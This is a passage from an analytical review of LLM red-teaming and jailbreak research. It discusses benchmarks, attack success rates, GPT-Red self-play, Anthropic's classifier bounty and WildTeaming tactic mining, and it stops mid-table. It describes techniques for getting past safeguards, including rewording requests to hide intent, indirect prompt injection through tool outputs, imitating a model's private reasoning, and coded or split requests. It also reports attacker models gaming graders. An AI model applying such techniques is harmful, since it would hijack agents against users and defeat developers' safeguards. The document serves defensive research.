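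The largest differences were between the two DEF CON events, with absolute deltas of 0.45 for conversation length and 0.39 for compression. Creo and colleagues take this as a sign that different groups of users behave alike, since the widest gap arose within one group. But the events were held a year apart, used different models and set participants different tasks. It is at least as likely that a red-team dataset is shaped more by what organisers ask for than by who takes part.

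Creo and colleagues conclude that the complexity of human jailbreaks has a practical limit, and that there is no endless arms race between attackers and defenders. They also report that users' messages in WildChat remained about equally toxic over time, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of a model update.

### When a jailbreak is a toxicity score

The conclusion depends heavily on how Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks. They used automatic toxicity scores from 0 to 1 instead of looking for attempts to get round a refusal, because they considered intent hard to measure. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5, as a successful jailbreak if the assistant's side did too, and as normal otherwise. By this rule, about 5% of the 2.2 million conversations were jailbreaks.

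A polite request for help with a poison would usually count as a normal conversation, even if the model answered it in full, while swearing at the chatbot over a bad recipe could count as a failed jailbreak. The study therefore compares abusive language with other language, so it isn't surprising that abusive messages are no more complex than the rest. The trend over time has the same limitation, since users could have changed their tactics completely without sounding any more or less toxic.

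A toxicity score is especially likely to miss careful attackers. In the experiment by Dinan and colleagues, people who were trying to get past a classifier swore much less than people who weren't, so a toxicity score would tend to flag the second group instead.

Creo and colleagues read a sample of the DEF CON conversations and found that most were not jailbreak attempts. Participants were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the system, perhaps before attacking it. A developer who labeled every message from a red-team event as an attack would train a guardrail to block ordinary questions.

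The study shows that red-team events and public logs don't differ drastically in the surface features of their text, but not whether they contain the same attacks. Researchers who count the tactics in each come closer to answering that question.

### Benchmarks full of alarming words

The standard benchmarks differ from both crowdworkers' conversations and contest entries, because each prompt states a harmful request in a sentence or so. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that two of the most popular, AdvBench and HarmBench, look nothing like real attacks. They expect a real attack to have three properties:

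- the attacker hides the harmful intent behind a request that looks innocent;
- the attacker words it carefully to get past safety filters;
- it differs from everyday prompts.

Golchin and Wetter listed the most frequent words and phrases in the benchmarks and found many that make criminal intent obvious, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". They think even unskilled attackers would rarely incriminate themselves like this.

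The prompts also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of each pair of prompts, with 1 meaning identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems, so AdvBench provides less evidence than its size suggests. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, though the figure for a matching sample of maths problems was 3.5%.

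Golchin and Wetter then had a language model reword the prompts to remove the alarming language but keep the intent. They tested ten models on the original and reworded prompts, after removing near-duplicates from AdvBench and leaving out the prompts that a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, had taken from AdvBench.

| Benchmark | Prompts tested | Mean success rate, original wording | Mean success rate, reworded |
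|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Rewording the prompts had a large effect on every model. On AdvBench, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.4% to 79.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. An answer to a reworded prompt counted as a success only if it served the original harmful purpose and was usable in practice, a stricter test than the one for the original prompts.

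The experiment has two weaknesses. The rewriting changed more than individual words, so the alarming language may not account for the whole difference. Also, GPT-5.1 both reworded the prompts and judged the answers, although the researchers compared its judgments with people's. Still, only very large judging errors could turn 4% into 88%. The result is good evidence that these models' refusals depended heavily on how a request was phrased, and that a low score on AdvBench is a poor guide to how a model handles requests that are worded differently.

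Golchin and Wetter's paper is much weaker evidence about real attackers, because they examined no misuse logs. They support their three properties with citations, mostly to older work on computer security, attacks on classifiers and the detection of unusual inputs. For hidden intent they cite, among other works, the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, whose attackers were crowdworkers told to be creative and avoid obvious profanity, so it is evidence of what people do when a developer asks them to attack.

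The properties can also conflict, because an attack that looks innocent enough to fool a filter will often resemble an everyday prompt and so not stand out from normal use. Creo and colleagues found little difference between jailbreaks and normal conversations, but their method of identifying jailbreaks was too crude to settle the question.

Many people who misuse AI systems may say directly what they want, at least on the first try. If 90% of real requests were as blunt as AdvBench's and the other 10% worked as often as the reworded prompts, the overall success rate would be about 12%. If only half were blunt, it would be 46%. Golchin and Wetter's results are compatible with either mix, and choosing between them requires data from observed misuse.

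The benchmark prompts may not be meant as complete attacks, since researchers commonly use them as payloads and apply a jailbreak to each. A payload has to be explicit so that a judge can tell whether the model complied. This is a fair reason for the format, but running the bare prompts through a model still can't show that it refuses nearly all misuse.

### What a success rate measures

Most of the figures so far are attack success rates, which are meaningful only if it is clear what they estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats a success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how often, and the conditions they work under. Few studies specify all three. Two success rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each study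 estimates its own accurately.

The number of attempts is an easy condition to overlook. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds about 5% of the time, and at least one of 392 succeeds about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison let a new method generate 392 answers per prompt and pick the most promising, while the older method generated one. Because of this difference, the new method's score of 89%, against 31% for the older one, doesn't show that it is a better attack.

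They also tested the effect of repetition alone by generating 50 answers from an old model, Llama 2 7B, to each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study of the same prompts, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks and less than 60% for many of the others.

Measuring success over a single attempt is a reasonable way to model a casual user, and measuring it over 50 attempts is a reasonable way to model a persistent one. A red team's success rate therefore reflects an assumption about how often real attackers try again, which a developer could check against its logs.

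Some of the 160 prompts were barely harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers such prompts will look unsafe even though its answers are acceptable.

The judge, usually another model, adds errors of its own. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

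recall × α + false positive rate × (1 − α),

where both error figures describe the judge. In an example from the paper, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For one system, it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. For the other, the figures are 76% and 16%, and the reported rate is 46%. The systems are equally safe, yet one looks considerably worse.

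The choice of judge can change which of two models looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common judges on the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given under a single type of attack. One of the researchers had labelled 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's as harmful, a difference well within chance. Llama 3 looked safer than Llama 2 under the HarmBench classifier (1.9% harmful against 4.4%) but more dangerous under OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%).

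The moderation tool had no category for misinformation, so it missed many harmful answers of that kind. It also flagged many refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Of the 58 answers it flagged, only 13 were harmful according to the human labels.

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest used one from an earlier paper or let the judge decide what counted as harm. Human judgement is also an inconsistent standard. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate attacks that a worker had already rated, agreement among the four was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

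Curators who keep only successful attacks use these same judgements to identify them. If a judge ignores misinformation, successful misinformation attacks will drop out of the dataset, leaving fewer examples for training the next guardrail.

### Searching for failures or sampling users

Many researchers think that red-teaming should look more like real misuse. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that the field has been working on the wrong problems. They want red teams to test products against clear safety specifications, base their attacks on "what real attackers might do", and attack whole systems instead of bare models. A deployed system can, for example, detect and ban malicious users. An attack that takes 50 attempts is less of a threat if the provider closes the account after ten, and testing the model alone would not reveal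 this.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reaches a similar view by comparing AI red-teaming with conventional computer security. It criticises AI red teams for ignoring easier routes to the same harm and for inventing threats without checking them against evidence. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, likewise describes the core of red-teaming as imitating real-world attacks on complete systems.

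A good reply is that red-teaming is meant to find failures, not to survey users. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, however unusual the person who found it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism. Most practitioners seem to share this view. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 described red-teaming as exploring a huge space of possible prompts. On this view, imitating typical users would be a poor use of a red team's time.

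A red team can be unrealistic on purpose. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. It recommends paying red-teamers to get past the safeguards as often as they can, so that the result is an upper bound on the risk. It also considers scoring the team by its worst category of request, which would push members to spread their effort evenly. The paper calls this version more conservative and less realistic.

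The reply is right about existence proofs, but a red team's success rate is an upper bound only if the team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for and tries the kinds of attack they would use. Leaving out some of those attacks can make a red team miss failures as well as misrepresent real misuse. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks without trying role-play, so their success rate could not have been an upper bound for people who did.

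The reply also doesn't cover everything developers do with the results. When they train a guardrail on the attacks, the mix of attacks affects what the guardrail learns, as Kaushik and colleagues' trial showed for question answering. If they publish a success rate to reassure the public, readers will assume it describes actual use. Developers often use the same attacks for all of these purposes, whatever the red team intended.

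Practitioners don't always distinguish searching for risks from measuring how common they are. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed considered a dataset representative because it contained samples from every category in a published list of risks. That is a reasonable goal for a search, but covering every category doesn't show how common each risk is. Another interviewee left out most fake news about celebrities because illegal activities seemed more serious. That judgement may be sound, but it makes the dataset reflect the researcher's priorities.

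*From Firewalls to Frontiers* proposes a compromise in which red teams build profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence and usage logs, update them often, and still leave room for speculative attacks. Speculative attacks are essential because profiles drawn from logs can include only attackers that someone noticed.

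## Defences trained on attacks that models generate

People write attacks slowly, and most of their attempts fail. Some developers now train a language model to write attacks instead, and use the results to train the models they release. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The developer gives an attacking model a goal, such as getting an AI agent to reveal a password, and the model writes an attack.
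2. The defending model responds, and a program or another model judges whether the attack succeeded.
3. The attacker earns a reward if the defender failed, and the defender earns one if it held out.
4. The training procedure adjusts both models so that they do more of whatever earned a reward, and the next round starts with the updated pair.

Researchers call training an attacker and a defender against each other self-play. Once the defender resists a trick, the attacker is no longer rewarded for it and has to find another. For the same reason, the human writers in Wallace's 20-round experiment produced better data against an updated target than against a fixed one.

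In the ideal case, self-play finds the defender D that solves

min over D of max over a in A of L(D, a),

where A is the set of attacks that the rules allow and L(D, a) is the harm that attack a does when D is the defender. The formula contains no term for how common each attack is. A defender that resisted everything in A would not need to know the real attack mix at all, which is a large part of the method's appeal. It would only matter whether real attacks fall inside A. Actual training is less thorough, because the attacker finds only some of the attacks in A and the defender learns only from those.

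An attacker model's reward strongly influences which attacks it finds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to make a model output a chosen phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report a similar trick from an attacker model at OpenAI. The defender was told not to output symbols or pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. A defender trained on failures like this learns about the grader but very little about misuse.

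Starting examples and payloads also narrow the search. An attacker that begins with descriptions of known jailbreaks tends to write variations on them, and its attacks will never target a kind of harm that its developer left off the list of goals. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier automated attackers were usually either varied or effective, but rarely both. To address this, they first generated a wide range of goals, then generated the attacks in a separate step.

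### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an internal attacking model, with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The work focused mainly on prompt injection, in which text from a less trusted source makes a model disobey a more trusted source. In the indirect form, an outsider plants the text in material that an agent reads. The agent contest run by Dziemian and colleagues tested this form. In the direct form, a user's message overrides the instructions of the company that built the product.

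An indirect injection usually harms the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user seeks forbidden help. GPT-Red was also trained on jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on them and on attacks that use images or unfold over several messages. Its results are therefore much better evidence about hijacked agents than about people who ask a chatbot for help with a weapon.

Each round of training started from a task that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as searching a set of documents. GPT-Red could alter one tool response or a few unimportant files. It received the user's latest message and the text it would replace, and it could test drafts on the defender and see the results before submitting one final attack. Sometimes it also received the probabilities the defender had assigned to each word, which an outside attacker would rarely have. Automatic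 checks gave no reward to attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender had to complete its original task as well as resist the attack, so it gained nothing by ignoring every document.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that an early version of the attacker found against one of nine defenders didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. The attacker began with crude commands to ignore previous instructions and later progressed to text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, which the defender then treated as its own.

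OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios of the agent contest, which it had not used in training, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Much of this gap seems to come from testing drafts on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts. The paper describes the results as average success rates, but the announcement describes them as shares of scenarios. These two measures can differ a lot when attackers have several tries.

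Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The contest was a poor test of people's ability to do this, because the organisers had fixed the harmful action in every scenario. GPT-Red also succeeded outside a benchmark, against a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price, order a new item to sell at a loss and cancel another customer's order.

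OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Who wrote them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain (coding) left out of training | OpenAI's automated attackers | Resisted more than 50% in every test, and 89% in the best |
| New attacks in the contest's scenarios | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
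| Attacks from the contest itself | People | Resisted 100% |
| Imitations of the model's private reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |

The first row is a demanding test because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also has the highest failure rates, between 11% and nearly 50%. By contrast, OpenAI reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Familiarity with the attacks may explain only part of the difference, because the two results concern different kinds of injection and the researchers chose some of the first row's attacks for their strength.

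The perfect score on human attacks is the best evidence that the gains carried over to another source, but people had written those attacks against earlier models and did not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Such attacks often fail on a stronger model, whatever its training. The direct injections have a similar limitation. Five of the six benchmarks came from attackers that OpenAI had trained, and the sixth, TensorTrust, came from an online game in which people wrote the attacks. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals.

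### Anthropic's list of rules and its paid attackers

Anthropic instead trained guardrails, called Constitutional Classifiers, which leave the protected model unchanged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, for example, the list permitted explaining school-level material and forbade content on obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also had a model write further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. That model received no reward for its attacks and did not improve as the classifiers did.

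The list makes the guardrail easy to update, since a developer can add a category and generate new data without waiting for anyone to attempt that kind of misuse. As a result, the guardrail also learns which requests are harmless largely from what the developer thought to write down.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made it answer ten forbidden questions. The company estimates that they spent 4,720 hours trying, and it paid out $95,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which was too much for use in a product.

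An improved version, built around chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the bounty's participants spent their thousands of hours attacking an earlier version, so the paper's two best-known results, the human testing and a refusal rate low enough for a product, come from different systems.

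Human testing found problems that synthetic attacks would be unlikely to reveal. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the guardrail had flagged an answer. In most of the other strong reports, participants exploited the grading by rewording questions until they looked harmless, or by drawing out very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

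Bounty data therefore reflect the rules of the bounty. When the researchers ran a random sample of the participants' prompts on a model without safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer by the bounty's standard, probably because people had changed the questions so much to get them past the guardrail. Someone who needed a real answer would have little use for most of those prompts. Some participants weren't attacking at all. In later rounds, Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who might be using the programme for something else.

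Further attacks by people exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could split a forbidden request across a longer, harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language that made no sense without the question. Anthropic had foreseen coded answers and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set them up, but people found ways round it. Because the output classifier didn't have access to the question, training it on more coded answers might not have helped much. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that assesses the question and answer together, then looked for versions that needed less computation.

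| Guardrail | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

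A serious break is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The final version needs little extra compute because its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the full classifier.

The cost savings are far too large to be due to chance, but the security gains are less certain. If the final version were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater because that calculation treats the attempts as independent, and they aren't. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the payments after testing the second version, so the top and bottom rows of the table measure somewhat different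 things by the standard that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing success rates.

Experts working outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants found none, so their results did not set an upper limit on what attackers could do. Expert attacks are also distinctive. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. The researchers picked the 28 for variety, so the proportion does not measure how often bounty hunters use ciphers, but it would be surprising if two-thirds of ordinary misusers used them. The same paper reports that an automated attack could evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers with high reliability.

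### People against programs

In 2024, automated attacks were a poor substitute for people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on a small open model, Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and each person had 30 minutes per request. Their success rate exceeded 70% against defences for which the reported success rates of automated, single-message attacks were in the single digits. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, people's success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

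The people in the experiment could hold a conversation and the programs could not, so the experiment changed two things at once. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. Later work suggests that conversation accounted for a good part of the human advantage. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes a program that succeeded 86% of the time with five messages and 35% with one. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same harmful aims.

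Li also found that people broke Cygnet, a commercial defence, more often than a related open one, even though Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. A developer who relied on automated results to choose between them would have picked the one that was weaker against people. Cygnet's own developers produced its automated results, which makes the comparison less exact, but automated tests could still rank defences wrongly.

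By 2025, automated attacks had become much stronger. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero. Attacks on one defence trained on prompt injections succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2%. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the challenges tested, though people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning.

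People still outperformed an automated search in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, but the result depends on whether people are scored as a group or individually. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, whereas the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. For a developer worried about a single attacker rather than a crowd, the individual scores are more relevant than the group's 100%.

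The earlier results came from different targets, tasks and ways of counting, so GPT-Red's 84% against 13% doesn't overturn them. But it makes it hard to argue that people are generally better at finding attacks that work in a scenario someone else has set up. People probably still have an advantage in choosing the scenario.

### What a defence learns from its own attacker

Generated attacks have a clear advantage over human red-teaming and logs because they can cover a new product before anyone has misused it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an earlier automated attacker, trained by OpenAI against a web-browsing agent, found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI could retrain the agent on these strategies before it had seen them in use.

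There is also a good argument for self-play over training on a fixed collection of attacks, however large. Nasr and colleagues broke three defences whose developers had trained them on attacks prepared in advance. They point out that in earlier research on image classifiers, only attacks optimised during training produced meaningful robustness. In OpenAI's experiments, too, defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when they trained against an improving attacker than when they trained against a fixed one.

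But the models in those image studies became robust only to the kinds of attack covered in training, and the same limit probably applies to language models. OpenAI chooses where GPT-Red writes and what goal it pursues, and a model checks whether its jailbreaks look like plausible conversations. Using many defenders keeps GPT-Red from settling on one trick, but doesn't add goals that nobody listed. A benchmark made by GPT-Red would not reveal the missing goals. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn, based on their own work, that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can overfit to a limited set of cases.

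A better test would train one copy of a model on generated attacks and another on an equal number of observed attacks, then have new attackers target both copies with goals they choose themselves. None of the experiments above does this. Developers can also combine the two sources, and OpenAI says it can feed tactics from real attackers into its training loop.

Wrongful refusals of harmless users are much easier to correct than missed attacks, because an attack that the guardrail has never learned to recognise causes no jump in any statistic. When Anthropic measured its prototype's refusal rate, it found that the prototype refused 44% of real traffic, so it expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds.

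## Jailbreak tactics mined from real chat logs

Developers can base model-written attacks on tactics from real users. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), Jiang and colleagues searched two public chat logs for the tactics people use to get round refusals, then had language models apply those tactics to new harmful requests. They used this method, WildTeaming, to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 examples. Models wrote the prompts in WildJailbreak, using tactics observed in real chats.

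### Who wrote the logs

Both logs come from free chatbot websites that didn't require an account. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from a site where visitors could try 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors had to accept terms of use that let the researchers release the conversations. Zheng and colleagues think most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise treats the log as a record of people probing and comparing models. Nobody asked these visitors to attack the models, but many came to see what the models would do, so part of the log is closer to active probing than to passive collection.

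For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for users' conversations. Users first agreed to data collection, then confirmed in a pop-up that the researchers could publish their data. These steps presumably deterred people planning serious crimes. By May 2024 the log held about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses; Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier release of 570,000 conversations. Zhao and colleagues warn that many users probably worked in IT, that links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and that anonymity may have attracted people with something to hide.

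Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in WildChat and appeared in 62% of the conversations it flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The other reported categories were harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. None of these categories covers fraud or malware, so the flags are little help in estimating how often people asked for either.

Many WildChat users didn't write their own jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most common jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times, from at most about 1,300 users. The most popular one was used 3,903 times by just 211 users. A red team that earns money for new attacks would have little reason to submit the same prompt thousands of times, but a deployed system has to handle every copy.

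### From conversations to tactics

WildTeaming reduces the logs to a list of tactics in five steps:

1. Jiang and colleagues took single-message conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the user's message or the model's reply.
2. They sent each message to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept it if a classifier called Llama Guard judged the answer harmful. This left 16,854 prompts.
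3. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand.
4. GPT-4 reduced each prompt to the plain request underneath, then listed the tactics in it, adding new ones to the original 35 where necessary.
5. A program grouped tactics with similar definitions, so that one tactic under several names would count once.

GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of jailbreak tactics, which the program sorted into 5,688 clusters. The tactics included role play, coded language and putting a content warning before the harmful material.

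The first two steps make this a selected sample, even though the users were real. Attacks that a filter catches easily look more common than they are, and a second filter can multiply the distortion. Suppose two types of attack, A and B, are equally common in the log. If the first filter catches 80% of A and 20% of B, and the second catches 70% of the remaining A and 30% of the remaining B, then 56% of A but only 6% of B end up in the mined set. It would contain about nine A attacks for each B attack.

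Both filters were poor at recognising disguised misuse. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines recall and precision. The moderation tool scored 6.8 at spotting harmful requests among jailbreak-style prompts, and Llama Guard scored 25.8 at spotting harmful answers to such prompts. The test used model-written prompts and covered kinds of harm that the moderation tool has no category for, so both filters may have done better on the logs. But developers would most like to find the jailbreaks that are subtle enough to fool the filters.

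Using a single model to decide which prompts "worked" probably did less damage. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 small models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The models came from separate pretraining runs but had the same safety training. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same data 93% as often. But the most successful of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the most successful against the other in only 27% of such pairs. A filter based on one model therefore seems adequate for collecting a broad pool of attacks but not for ranking them.

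WildTeaming is also restricted to single messages, so it would miss any attack that a user built up gradually over several turns. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn.

### Counting tactics

Jiang and colleagues applied the same GPT-4 labelling to prompts from other sources and concluded that chat logs contain a greater variety of tactics than any of them. Three of the sources, PAIR, TAP and PAP, are automated methods that use a language model to rewrite a harmful request. Another, Do Anything Now, is a collection of jailbreaks that other researchers had gathered in the wild.

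| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 |
| Both logs together | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| Do Anything Now | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 |
| Anthropic's red-team data | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |

The cluster counts are not comparable because the logs supplied 16,854 prompts and Anthropic's data supplied 500, and a larger sample is more likely to include rare tactics. A tactic found in one prompt in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing in the smaller sample and is almost certain to appear in the larger one. A fair comparison would draw 500 prompts from every source.

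The counts suggest that neither log comes close to covering what users try. The separate totals for the two logs add up to 6,429, so if the program grouped tactics consistently, only about 740 clusters occurred in both, less than a third of the clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A third log would probably add many new clusters, although some of the rare ones may be GPT-4's unusual descriptions of common tactics.

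The number of tactics per prompt doesn't depend on sample size, but it has other problems. Jiang and colleagues used the second filter to remove blunt requests from the logs but describe no such filter for Anthropic's data, where most attacks had failed. Log prompts are also longer, which leaves more room for tactics. The average user message is about 296 tokens in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 19 in a related Anthropic dataset.

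GPT-4 also used a broad definition of a tactic. The 35 hand-written definitions include asking politely, specifying a writing style, fixing the output format and adding irrelevant details to a story. A polite request for a long erotic story in vivid prose could therefore count as using several tactics without any attempt to get round a refusal, and sexual requests dominate the flagged messages. The instructions to GPT-4 also described every prompt as a jailbreaking version of a simpler one, which encouraged it to find tactics.

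Another reason for caution is that almost half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were with Vicuna-13B, which had no safety training. The moderation tool flagged users' messages in 15,925 of these conversations and the model's replies in 13,463, so people seem to have got what they wanted most of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 368 and 109. Users don't need jailbreaks when a model rarely refuses, which may be why LMSYS-Chat-1M has fewer tactics per prompt than WildChat, where every conversation was with an OpenAI model.

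The gap between 6.26 and 1.77 is still large enough to be good evidence that some users send much more elaborate prompts than Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote. It is weak evidence about the typical misuser, because the second filter was meant to remove the plain requests that such a person sends. The Do Anything Now collection scored higher than the logs. If the mined prompts include many copies of shared jailbreaks like these, their average partly reflects a few people whose prompts many others copied.

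### Training on rewritten attacks

To make WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50,050 direct harmful requests in 13 categories, including fraud, misinformation and privacy violations. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then rewrote these requests with between two and seven randomly chosen tactics from the logs, which produced 82,728 jailbreaks. The rest of the set consists of 50,050 harmless direct requests that resemble harmful ones and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

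Choosing tactics at random ignores which harmful requests users paired them with. Users may have developed most of these tactics to obtain sexual stories, and nobody has shown that people who want help with fraud use the same ones. However, random choice does produce variety. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, WildTeaming found at least one working attack for 79.9% of harmful requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. But when they averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks in 30 tries, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR scored 44.9%.

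The researchers then trained copies of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples, from which they had removed refusals, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table's three middle columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the last column shows how often the model refused harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

| Safety data added | Direct requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | Do Anything Now templates | Harmless look-alikes refused |
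|---|---|---|---|---|
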